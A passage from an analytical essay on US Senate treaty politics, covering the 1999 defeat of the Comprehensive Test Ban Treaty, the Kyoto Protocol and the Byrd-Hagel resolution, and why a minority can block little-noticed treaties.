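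The directors clarified their testimony the next day in a joint letter, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. They wrote that there could never be a guarantee, but that they were "confident" that a fully supported programme would maintain the deterrent without nuclear testing. The letter changed few minds, if any. On 13 October James Inhofe, a Republican who had heard the directors testify, still denied in the Congressional Record that they favoured the treaty.

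The letter is consistent with the testimony, since both express confidence without certainty. Senators differed over whether confidence was enough. Lugar wanted "complete faith" in any substitute for testing. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas said in a *Senate Floor Speech* that "close is not good enough" for a permanent treaty. But testing could not have given them certainty either. The Livermore report that Kyl quoted warned that there is no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" nuclear weapon.

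Biden found a contradiction in the opponents' case. They held that a hostile state could rely on a crude, untested bomb, but that the United States could not rely on 6,000 sophisticated weapons it had tested for decades. The comparison is a little unfair, because a crude bomb has wide margins for error and a compact missile warhead does not. Still, for deterrence to fail, an enemy would have to bet its survival on nearly all of those weapons failing at once.

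### Whether other states would stop testing

The opponents also argued that the treaty would not stop other countries. A state can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. North Korea and Iraq had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never to have nuclear weapons, and had pursued them anyway. Kyl saw no reason why such states would honour a promise not to test weapons they had already promised not to have. Lugar agreed that one more rule would not restrain a government that had broken the first. Kyl also observed that India, Pakistan, Russia, China and France had all tested since the United States stopped.

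That last claim is weaker than it sounds. Russia has announced no test since the Soviet Union's last one in 1990. France and China finished testing in 1996, before the test-ban treaty opened for signature, and India and Pakistan never signed it. These examples show that American restraint alone had not stopped other states from testing, but not that states would test after signing a treaty against it. By 1999 no signatory had admitted to doing so.

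Supporters thought the treaty would preserve the American lead by keeping Russia and China from improving their warheads, and would make it harder for India and Pakistan to move on to thermonuclear weapons. They did not expect it to prevent a country from building its first bomb. Kyl's own evidence supported this view. He quoted George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, who had told the Senate that testing was unnecessary for a basic bomb but "becomes critical" for more advanced designs.

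Supporters also saw the treaty as part of a bargain. Kimball writes that states without nuclear weapons had agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, largely because the nuclear powers had promised a test ban. If the United States rejected the test ban, those states might doubt the rest of the bargain.

Each side was therefore largely right about a different danger. The treaty would have removed almost none of the risk from a government that wanted one crude bomb, but it could have removed a good deal of the risk from larger and more advanced arsenals if the states concerned joined and complied. The opponents spoke mostly about Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which made the treaty look weaker than it was.

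### Whether anyone would notice cheating

The treaty's negotiators had designed the monitoring network to detect explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT and about a fifteenth the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Kyl objected that this figure applied only to states that did not try to hide their tests. A state could set off its device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. This could reduce the tremor by a factor of up to 70, so that a one-kiloton test would look like a 14-ton one. A state could also explode a device on a barge in mid-ocean, where investigators might detect the blast but could not tell whose it was.

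The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, Lugar (1999) complained that Russia considered very small nuclear releases lawful while the United States considered them forbidden. He thought the inspection rules were too weak as well. The United States would need 29 other council members to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected site, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection went ahead unless the members voted to stop it. Even if inspectors found proof, the likely penalty was sanctions, which had not stopped governments determined to have the bomb. In *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, Owens (1999) doubted that the Clinton administration would impose even sanctions, since it had not punished China for sending missiles to Pakistan.

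Secretary of Defense William Cohen conceded that the United States could not detect every hidden test, but he and the military chiefs argued that tests small enough to hide would not matter. According to Kimball, a state learns little about a two-stage warhead from an explosion of less than a few hundred tons. Kimball also thought that a violator would have to consider the risk of exposure, which inspectors can create even if they don't catch every violator.

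The disagreement was about tests with yields from a few hundred tons to a few kilotons, which were large enough to teach a weapon designer something but small enough that a careful cheater might hide them. Kyl noted that the United States had generally tested its own new designs at yields between one and ten kilotons. Russia or China might have managed to muffle a test at the bottom of that range by setting it off in an underground cavity. A country with no testing experience would have found this much harder, because it would have needed to predict its bomb's yield before it could dig a suitable cavity.

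A state that could test in secret under the treaty could also do so without it. Rejecting the treaty did not help American intelligence agencies detect tests, and it denied them the right to request inspections. Rejection left the United States free to test in response, but this had little immediate use because the country was not testing and few opponents of the treaty proposed that it should start.

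### Which threat seemed remote

Both sides asked senators to act on a forecast. Supporters warned that nuclear weapons would spread, which was easy to imagine because India and Pakistan had each exploded several devices within three weeks in May 1998, seventeen months before the vote. Opponents warned that American warheads would decay over several decades, which had not yet happened. The 51 senators who voted against the treaty acted as if the slower, less certain danger was more serious, so the vote can't be explained simply by legislators ignoring distant dangers.

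Senators may have taken the risk of a weak arsenal more seriously than a nuclear race between India and Pakistan because a weak arsenal would have endangered the United States and its allies. The race threatened mainly Indians and Pakistanis, which made it socially remote for Americans.

The vote is also poor evidence that senators refuse to accept burdens now. The country was already paying for stewardship and had already stopped testing, and the opponents did not want to reverse either policy. Two days after the vote, Republicans who had voted no declared support for the moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government bulletin. They objected to making the restriction permanent. Another opponent told the Senate, in the Congressional Record, that he liked agreements that involved a single country and had "an end time". This position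 resembles the case for waiting until the evidence improves, though it assumes that other states will also wait.

The threat's remoteness had more effect on how much attention the treaty received. Lugar said that many senators knew little about the treaty, and that even members of the national security committees had treated it as "an issue floating on the periphery of our concerns". He blamed Clinton, who had let two years pass without a campaign for it. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar, told reporters the day after the vote that the American public had also "gone to sleep" on the question and did not see nuclear weapons as an imminent danger. His remarks are in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*.

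The polls support him. Immediately after the vote, 47 percent of Americans called it a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing, while 27 percent said neither or didn't know. In June, voters had preferred a candidate who supported the treaty to one who opposed it by 62 percent to 31. Democrats hoped to use this in the 2000 election, and Vice President Al Gore ran a television advertisement about the treaty the day after the vote. Other issues decided the election, and opponents of the treaty had correctly guessed that few people who favoured it would choose a candidate because of it.

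### Politics or the merits

Kimball has always held that politics decided the vote. *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009) again attributes the defeat to supporters' miscalculations, partisan hostility and senators who had not studied the subject. John Isaacs, a fellow campaigner, thought the debate was at least three parts politics to one part substance. Clinton accused the Republicans of "partisan politics of the worst kind" (*The President's News Conference*, 1999). Lott and Kyl maintained that the treaty had failed on its merits, and *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (Kagan, 1999) praised the Republican senators for responsibility and courage.

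The procedural vote on 13 October is the best evidence for Kimball's argument. Twenty-four Republicans had asked in writing for a postponement. If five of them had voted with the Democrats, the motion to return to the treaty would have failed and they would have got the postponement, but none did. John Warner of Virginia, who had helped organise the letter, explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader. Lott had angered conservatives two years earlier by supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention, and had told Democrats he would not go through that again. A purely technical dispute would also not have divided the parties so neatly.

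But these facts explain why the vote came in October 1999 better than they explain why the treaty lacked support. By the end of September, 42 senators had promised to vote no, so the treaty could have had at most 58 votes. Kimball can fairly say that they made up their minds before the hearings, but they had already heard the case against the treaty from Kyl's group, which had been briefing them for months while the administration did almost nothing.

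Partisanship alone does not easily explain Lugar's vote. He had led the Senate's work on several arms treaties, including one that Clinton wanted, and he disliked the rushed procedure. His statement dealt in detail with stockpile reliability, inspections and penalties. In an article in the Congressional Record (1999), opponents called a two-thirds majority inconceivable without him. Pete Domenici, Ted Stevens and Warner had also voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and voted against this one. Party loyalty may have made their decision easier, but it had not kept them from supporting the earlier treaty.

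Later events also count against the idea that the Senate merely ran out of time. *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 2011) responded to the Obama administration's plans for a campaign to persuade senators and the public. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Is Still a Bad Idea* (Poortinga, 2015) reports that the secretaries of state and energy wanted the Senate to reconsider. Neither effort produced a vote. Obama's party held as many as 60 Senate seats in 2009 and 2010, and Helms was no longer there to obstruct the treaty, but the party could not win the Republican votes it still needed for a two-thirds majority.

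The most convincing explanation combines the two. Democrats demanded a vote without knowing how many opponents Kyl had signed up, and that political accident turned a stalled treaty into a rejected one. But a real disagreement about the arsenal and about cheating kept the treaty short of 67 votes before and after. Its permanence made that disagreement harder to settle, because a senator who is unsure whether stewardship will work can accept a ten-year ban more easily. American negotiators had at first asked for a special right to leave after ten years. That might have satisfied Republicans, but other countries would not accept it. Thomas Graham, a former arms negotiator, recalled at the press conference that states without nuclear weapons had answered by proposing to limit the Non-Proliferation Treaty to ten years too.

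### How the forecasts fared

The United States did not ratify the treaty but kept observing the testing moratorium, so the opponents' main forecast can be compared with what happened to an arsenal that went without tests. In 2002 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the country could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing if the laboratories had enough money and skilled staff. A second committee reached the same conclusion in 2012 and found that scientists understood the weapons better than they had ten years before. Schlesinger had told senators that the plutonium cores in some warheads might last only 35 years. In 2006 the government published laboratory studies that put the minimum lifetime of most cores at 85 years or more.

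Kyl was right about some of the difficulties. He had doubted whether the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at the centre of the stewardship programme, would ever achieve fusion ignition, and it did so only in December 2022, long after the original target. The committees' conclusions also depended on continued funding, which the Senate in 1999 could not promise for later Congresses. Even so, the warheads lasted far better than the six former secretaries of defense had expected.

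The supporters' forecasts were also poor. Spurgeon Keeny, the director of the Arms Control Association, predicted in the Los Angeles Times that the vote would soon lead India and Pakistan to test again. Neither country announced another test in the next quarter-century. A month after the vote, the Pacific Forum, a research institute, correctly forecast that no state would resume testing immediately.

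North Korea was the exception. It conducted six nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017, as the opponents had said a determined government would. It had never signed the test ban and had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, so American ratification would probably have made no difference.

North Korea's tests did show that the monitoring network could detect small explosions. The 2006 explosion had a yield of less than a kiloton, and seismic stations in many countries recorded it although the network was still incomplete. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive gas. The network also detected the five later tests. In 2002 the National Academies had estimated that the network could detect explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa, and that a state could not count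 on hiding one larger than a kiloton or two. Lugar had told his colleagues that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons.

North Korea, however, wanted the world to know that it had the bomb, so its tests are weak evidence about decoupling. The 1999 dispute over very small or muffled explosions continues. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests that broke the American zero-yield standard, but offered no public proof. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and of muffling others. The organisation that runs the monitoring network replied that it had recorded nothing it could identify as a nuclear test. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can request an on-site inspection to find out.

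The Senate's refusal also did harm that appeared only much later. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, less than a year after the Senate rejected it. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, which he presented as matching the American position. Russia kept its signature, as the United States had, and said that it would not test unless the Americans did. Putin had other reasons to threaten the West during the war in Ukraine, but the Senate's vote gave him a ready justification. Russia's withdrawal left the treaty without nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect.

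Two years later the American moratorium came into doubt. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Such tests are lawful under the treaty and have been part of stewardship since the 1990s. But Trump had not ruled out a nuclear explosion, and because the Senate never approved the treaty, a president who wanted one would only have to announce that the United States no longer intended to join.

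## Costs now and rivals exempt: the Kyoto Protocol

Senators who opposed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, like those who opposed the test ban, doubted that the treaty would work. They also objected that Americans would have to pay while China, India and other competitors paid nothing, a complaint that hardly came up in the test-ban debate. They wanted reciprocity, meaning that rivals should accept comparable limits over the same period. Because the protocol never came to a vote, the best evidence of what senators thought is a resolution they passed 95 to 0, four and a half months before negotiators finished the text.

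### What the protocol required

Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat in the atmosphere and warm the planet. The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on six of these gases for about 40 industrialised countries, including Russia and much of eastern Europe. Together they had to bring their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5 percent below the 1990 level. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could go 8 percent above its own.

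The American target looked larger or smaller depending on how it was measured. Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, said in a speech in the Congressional Record (1998) that the Clinton administration regarded it as a cut of about 3 percent, because the protocol gave credit for forests that absorb carbon and measured three synthetic gases against 1995 instead of 1990. But American emissions were rising, so by 2008 to 2012, he said, the country would have to emit over 30 percent less than it otherwise would.

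A country did not have to make all its cuts at home. Under emissions trading, a country that stayed below its limit could sell the difference to one that exceeded its own. A country could also earn credits by paying for cleaner power stations or factories abroad, either in other industrialised countries or, through the Clean Development Mechanism, in poorer ones. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so it makes sense to cut emissions where that costs least. American negotiators had pushed hard for these provisions and won them after a difficult debate.

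The protocol set no emission limits for some 130 developing countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. In the 1995 Berlin Mandate, governments had agreed to excuse developing countries from any new commitments in the coming round of talks.

### The climate treaty the Senate had approved

The protocol added to an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in June 1992 and ratified it that October, after the Senate approved it the same month. The convention called on all its members to adopt policies to limit emissions, and on industrialised countries to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. That goal was voluntary, as Byrd explained when he introduced his resolution in June 1997 (*Senate Resolution 98*, Congressional Record, 1997).

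The convention is the closest thing to a control for Kyoto. It addressed the same danger five years earlier and was subject to the same two-thirds rule. Scientists were less sure of the danger then. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, did not conclude until 1995 that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence on the climate. If remoteness alone could defeat a treaty, the convention should have had more trouble than Kyoto, but it had almost none.

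The comparison doesn't rule out short-sightedness in the Senate, because the convention cost so little. A legislature unwilling to make sacrifices now for distant benefits would still approve a treaty that demanded none. Party control had also reversed, from a Republican president and a Democratic Senate in 1992 to a Democratic president and a Republican Senate in 1997.

The comparison is more useful for understanding reciprocity. Like the protocol, the convention set heavier commitments for rich countries than for poor ones, and senators accepted that. They objected to unequal terms only when the terms became binding. The Foreign Relations Committee had prepared for this in its 1992 report on the convention, which specified that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate.

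Most industrialised countries missed the voluntary goal. Jon Kyl, who later organised the votes against the test ban, said in the Congressional Record (1997) that Britain and Germany were the only major developed countries likely to meet it. Britain was switching from subsidised coal to North Sea gas, and Germany was replacing old East German power stations. American emissions were on course to exceed the goal by about 10 percent. Russia had met it, Byrd said, because its economy was in free fall. The Clinton administration first called for binding limits in July 1996.

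### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Byrd's partner was Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, and by the day of the vote 63 other senators had joined them as sponsors. The resolution expressed the "sense of the Senate", an opinion with no legal force. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries unless the agreement also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing ones "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any climate agreement that would cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

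The senators also wanted any such treaty to come with a detailed account of the laws and regulations it would require and an analysis of its costs. They asked for a bipartisan group to monitor the negotiations, and several of its members, including Hagel, went to Kyoto. Byrd complained that senators too often limited themselves to accepting or rejecting a finished text. He wanted the negotiators to know the Senate's terms while they could still change the treaty.

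The Senate debated the resolution for two hours on 25 July 1997 and passed it 95 to 0. Three of the five absent senators were sponsors. The senators who voted for it disagreed about what it meant. Trent Lott thought developing countries would have to comply with the same regulations at the same time as developed ones. Byrd denied this. He wanted each country to make binding commitments "of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization", which could start modest.

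John Kerry of Massachusetts, who managed half the debating time, thought the wording gave a poor country five years or longer to reach a goal, provided it acted in good faith. Kyl thought this was too loose, because a country could keep to the timetable with a limit too lax to matter. Senators could therefore vote yes whether they hoped for a treaty that China might accept or expected China to refuse.

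### Who doubted the warming

Hagel opened the debate by arguing that the need for a treaty was questionable but "the harm that it would cause is certain". He described the science as inconclusive and contradictory, and cited 18 years of satellite data showing a slight cooling. He thought a country should be certain it had a problem before it chose a solution.

Byrd spoke next and disagreed with his co-sponsor, because he thought there was enough evidence to act immediately. Part of that evidence was his own memory. At 79, he believed that the heatwaves, droughts and storms of his later years were worse than those of his youth. This fits Weber's finding that people worry most about things that have happened to them. Six months later Byrd told the Senate that he needed no scientific evidence to feel that something was going on.

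Kerry answered the argument about satellites by saying that they measured temperatures thousands of feet up, where volcanic particles and ozone loss had hidden the warming that thermometers recorded on the ground. Researchers later found errors in the satellite analysis, and the corrected record also shows warming.

Kerry called the sponsors a "strange hybrid" because some of them wanted no treaty at all and others considered the danger serious. The debate supports his description. Twenty-four senators spoke or submitted statements before the vote. By a rough count, ten Republicans questioned the science, while eight Democrats and one Republican, John Chafee of Rhode Island, treated warming as a real danger. The other five mostly discussed jobs and fairness.

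Some of the doubters argued for waiting. Frank Murkowski of Alaska cited an analysis by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, which found that a gradual reduction would cost a fifth as much as the same reduction made quickly, because companies could replace their equipment as it wore out. But greenhouse gases accumulate, and Kerry pointed out that those already in the air would keep warming the planet for 75 years or more. Hagel's Democratic colleague from Nebraska, Bob Kerrey, quoted the economist William Nordhaus, who expected that proof, if it ever came, would probably arrive after the effects had become irreversible. Murkowski's evidence also supported starting slow cuts early more than it supported having no agreement.

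Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana, came closest to claiming that legislatures neglect distant threats. He told the Senate that democracies deal well with immediate crises and badly with dangers that build up gradually. He still supported the resolution because he thought no treaty could succeed without China and hoped that a debate would make the public pay attention.

### Why the exemption mattered

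Senators objected to exempting developing countries partly because they doubted the treaty would work without them. Hagel called the exemption a "fatal flaw" because it would let global emissions keep rising whatever Americans did. Byrd expected China to burn 42 percent of the world's coal by 2015 and the United States 16 percent. Official projections showed developing countries' emissions overtaking those of the industrialised world around 2015.

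The protocol would have achieved little by itself. It would have lowered temperatures in 2050 by no more than 0.07 degrees Celsius, according to an estimate cited in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (Lieberman 2009), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. That would have removed only a very small share of the risk, so a senator could take warming seriously and still judge that the protocol failed the cost-benefit test.

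Supporters valued the protocol mainly as a first step towards stricter agreements that would include every country. Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, thought the exemption would make those agreements harder to reach, since countries that gained an advantage from it would have little reason to give it up.

Senators also feared that factories would move abroad and take their emissions with them. A draft study for the Department of Energy examined limits on six industries, including steel, chemicals and cement. It concluded that the limits would not cut emissions significantly and would mainly shift output and jobs to countries outside the agreement. The objection therefore appealed to people who seldom agreed. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed the draft treaty, as did manufacturers and the largest farmers' organisation. Barbara Mikulski, a Democrat from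 Maryland, said jobs were her one reason for supporting the resolution.

Developing countries answered that the industrialised world had put most of the greenhouse gases into the atmosphere and could better afford to cut back. Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington state, accepted much of this and wanted to help poorer countries with money and technology. The United States had 4 percent of the world's people and produced about a fifth of its carbon emissions. Byrd replied that "the time for pointing fingers is over" and that poorer countries would suffer most from a warmer climate.

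The two arguments were compatible, because one was about past emissions and the other about future ones. Byrd himself took account of both by proposing binding limits that would start loose and tighten as a country grew richer, but China refused even these.

The senators relied on projections that underestimated developing countries' emissions. China's emissions caught up with those of the United States by 2007, according to *Kyoto Anniversary* (2007), an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group that had opposed the protocol. Lieberman writes that developing countries as a whole began to emit more than developed ones in 2005, a decade earlier than projected.

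### What compliance would have cost

When the Senate voted on the resolution, nobody could calculate the cost of the treaty, because the negotiators hadn't yet agreed on the limits. The administration had been promising an economic model for more than a year. A week before the vote, Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress that the effort to build one had failed.

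Opponents had many estimates of their own. The AFL-CIO expected a loss of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, estimated that holding emissions at their 1990 level would reduce economic growth by 1 percent a year at first and by 3 percent later. None of these studies could account for trading rules that did not exist yet.

Two official estimates followed in 1998 and were far apart. In July the Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of national output. In October the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, put it at $100 billion to $397 billion a year, the range Lieberman quotes.

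Most of the gap came from assumptions about trading. The council assumed that American companies could buy most of the required reductions cheaply abroad, and that important developing countries would join the market. In the agency's most expensive case, the United States made the whole 7 percent cut at home. In its cheapest, American emissions rose to 24 percent above the 1990 level, and the country bought the remaining reductions from others. Unlike the council, the agency also counted temporary losses of output while the economy adjusted to higher energy prices.

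The low estimate therefore depended on conditions that the treaty did not meet. No major developing country had accepted a limit, and Hagel had told the Senate that he opposed emissions trading in "any sort or form". Byrd disagreed with Hagel about trading and did not think the country could plausibly meet its target without it.

American power companies had been able to trade permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, since 1990, and Baucus said the programme had cost less than a tenth of what industry predicted. A market among governments is harder to run than a domestic one, and the negotiators at Kyoto had left the rules on compliance for later.

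In retrospect the lower estimates look more plausible. American emissions grew much more slowly than forecasters expected, partly because of the 2008 recession and cheap natural gas. Between 2008 and 2012 they were never more than about 15 percent above the 1990 level. Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism eventually sold for less than a euro, though partly because the United States, which might have been the largest buyer, had stayed out.

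Few of these costs were immediate, since the limits began in 2008, more than ten years after the Senate's vote. Even a low cost could exceed the benefit to Americans alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this comparison of domestic costs and benefits to explain why the United States treated Kyoto so differently from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### Signed, shelved and rejected

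In January 1998 Byrd told the Senate that the protocol passed neither test and had "virtually no chance" of winning two-thirds of the votes. He had no doubt about the first test, because China's answer at Kyoto had been an unambiguous no. He admitted, on the second, that nobody yet understood the economic effects. He still thought it might be prudent to take cost-effective measures against warming, as a kind of insurance, and he called the protocol "a work in progress". He had already written to Clinton, asking him not to sign until the negotiators had brought in the larger developing countries, because he feared that an early signature would encourage those countries to hold out.

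The administration signed the protocol anyway on 12 November 1998, but said it would not submit it to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. They didn't, so Jesse Helms, who had demanded that the protocol be submitted in exchange for hearings on the test ban, never got the chance to defeat it. Congress also barred government agencies from spending money to implement the protocol before the Senate approved it.

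In March 2001 George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world and would cause serious harm to the American economy. These were the resolution's two tests, and he cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote for it. Hagel defended him in the Congressional Record (2001), saying that the president had "merely stated the obvious" when he declared the protocol dead. He wanted to return to the 1992 convention and negotiate something better from there.

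The Competitive Enterprise Institute thought Bush had handled the matter badly. It wanted him to withdraw the American signature or send the protocol to the Senate, where it expected the treaty to be overwhelmingly defeated. A recorded vote would have shown Europeans that the opposition went well beyond one president.

### Refusals and reversals in other countries

The protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17 percent. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the others could not reach the threshold without Russia.

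Russia used this position to win concessions. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, so its limit cost it nothing and left it a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. In May 2004 the European Union agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would have a positive effect on Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. Its long hesitation had much more to do with what other governments would offer than with how distant the danger seemed.

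**Australia** refused to ratify even though its target allowed its emissions to grow. Prime Minister John Howard said in June 2002 that ratifying would lead to job losses and damage industry, and complained that the United States and the developing countries were not taking part. The cabinet made this decision, and Parliament did not have to reject the treaty. The Labor Party won the election of November 2007 after years of drought, and Kevin Rudd signed the ratification papers on his first day as prime minister. The United States and China still had no limits under the protocol, but by then the first compliance period was a month away and Australia was not far from its generous target.

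Canada's House of Commons approved ratification in December 2002 by 195 votes to 77, even though the United States, its largest trading partner, had refused to ratify. Canada's emissions then kept rising because no government was willing to impose the necessary cuts. In December 2011 a Conservative government announced that Canada would withdraw. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that withdrawing would save Canada about 14 billion Canadian dollars in foreign emissions credits, and that a treaty without the two largest emitters could not work.

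Canada's parliament accepted a treaty against a distant threat while the costs were also distant, and a later government abandoned it when those costs arrived. Ratification is therefore weak evidence that a country will pay. The countries that stayed in the protocol did meet their targets for 2008 to 2012, nine of them by buying credits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Lieberman had both called the protocol a failure before that period ended.

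### A fatal flaw or a pretext

Lieberman argues that the United States never ratified the protocol because it violated the Senate's resolution, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the Senate for its foresight about China. The opposite reading is that the exemption was a pretext for senators who would have rejected any binding limit.

There is good evidence that the objection to exempting rivals was a pretext for some senators. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who co-sponsored the resolution, told the Senate that he would oppose ratification whatever happened, because the science was "not there". Kyl presumed that many supporters of the resolution would accept binding limits on the United States "under no circumstances". If all 45 Democrats had voted for a treaty that included China, it would still have needed 22 of the 55 Republicans. Ten of the 13 Republicans who spoke in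 the debate had questioned the science. Those who spoke probably held stronger opinions than their colleagues, but if the other Republicans had similar views, the treaty would have failed.

Byrd's objection to the exemption was sincere. He told the administration exactly what would satisfy him, praised the parts of the protocol he liked and kept asking for a treaty the Senate could approve. Many Democrats agreed with him, and the exemption turned them against a treaty they might otherwise have supported. The protocol lost one group of senators because it exempted China and another because they did not believe in the danger, and either group alone was probably large enough to block it.

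A 2005 vote suggests that some senators had stopped insisting on reciprocity. The Senate adopted a resolution calling for mandatory limits on American emissions, provided that they did not significantly harm the economy. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute complained, the programme only had to encourage other countries to do the same. Fifty-three senators voted to keep the resolution alive, which was a majority but 14 fewer than a treaty would need.

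The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the best test of the two readings, because it ended the formal exemption. Every country, including China, sets its own target and reports on its progress, but no country is legally required to meet its target. The George W. Bush administration had wanted a similar agreement, with commitments from China and a flexible structure, according to a post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog.

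*The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Milkoreit) argues that American domestic politics did much to shape the agreement's terms. It uses the two-level game model, in which a negotiator has to satisfy foreign governments and domestic politicians with the same text. China's participation thus accompanied the loss of binding limits. The international law scholar Bodansky (2016) considered this modest approach a firmer foundation than Kyoto's. *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength* (Browne, 2025) likewise attributes much of Kyoto's failure to its binding targets and penalties.

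Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate. In June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave it, and he complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for years. Susan Biniaz, who had been a State Department lawyer in the climate talks, found it strange that hardly anyone mentioned the Byrd-Hagel resolution. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel*, she points out that the resolution covered any later climate agreement as well as Kyoto, and that it had influenced the policies of Clinton, Bush and Obama. But neither the Trump administration nor the Senate seems to have used it to judge whether the country should stay in the Paris Agreement.

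The silence may have arisen because the first test applied only to agreements that imposed new emissions commitments on industrialised countries. The Paris targets were not binding, so opponents could not easily say that the agreement had failed the test. They could still argue, as Trump did, that China's pledge was weaker than America's. But most of those who had demanded Chinese participation in 1997 did not support the agreement when they got some of it. This suggests that, for many Republicans, the exemption had not been the main objection.

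Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, again without a Senate vote, and Trump left it a second time. On 28 January 2026 Republican senators introduced a bill that would require the Senate's advice and consent before the United States entered or re-entered any international climate agreement. The American Institute of Physics page *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. Including the sponsor, the bill has the support of 24 senators, ten fewer than the 34 needed to block a treaty when everyone votes. Its title rejects climate treaties outright, whereas Byrd and Hagel set conditions that a better treaty could meet.

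The same month, the Trump administration also moved to withdraw from the 1992 convention. Most observers had thought this unnecessary because the United States was already leaving the Paris Agreement, according to the Harvard podcast CleanLaw (2026). The convention had no binding limits for China to escape, and Hagel had wanted to return to it.

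## Why a little-noticed treaty can be blocked by a minority

The Senate voted down the test-ban treaty although most Americans wanted it approved. Senators felt free to ignore them mainly because few of those voters cared much about the treaty.

### Support and salience

A treaty can have wide support but low salience, meaning that most people who tell a pollster they favour it would never choose a candidate for that reason. Suppose 80 percent of voters favour a treaty and 20 percent oppose it, but only 2 percent of the supporters would vote on the issue, against 15 percent of the opponents. A senator who backs the treaty then gains the votes of 1.6 percent of the electorate (0.80 × 0.02) and loses those of 3 percent (0.20 × 0.15), a net loss of 1.4 points, although four-fifths of her voters agree with her. She would break even only if 3.75 percent of the supporters voted on the issue.

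The imbalance can be worse in a primary election, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. If a fifth of the electorate votes in a senator's primary, and the committed opponents all belong to her party and vote, they make up 15 percent of the primary vote. Many of the committed supporters may belong to the other party and so cannot help her in the primary.

The public often pays little attention to treaties. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) cites a Pew Research Center poll from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. In it, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty, though most favoured it. Public support for the International Criminal Court was as high as 70 percent in 2012, yet senators who opposed the court saw no electoral reason to change their minds. In *An Opportunity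 Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse 2015), a State Department official explained the problem by saying that treaties "don't have a constituency".

Opponents are likely to care more when a treaty's costs fall on a few people and its benefits are spread thinly. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, expected the people with the most at stake to have special influence over whether an agreement passes. Kyoto fits this pattern, since its costs threatened particular industries and unions while its benefit, a slightly cooler planet, would be shared by everybody. Arms control fits less well because few interest groups take part in those debates, and Kreps and colleagues note that those that do are mostly ideological. Senators therefore have more freedom when voting on arms treaties and are more likely to follow a colleague who knows the subject.

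### What a two-thirds rule does to a negotiation

Putnam, also a political scientist, devised the two-level game model that Milkoreit applied to the Paris Agreement. In this model, a move that makes sense with foreign governments can be ruinous with the legislators, interest groups and officials at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would get enough votes at home a "win-set", and two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

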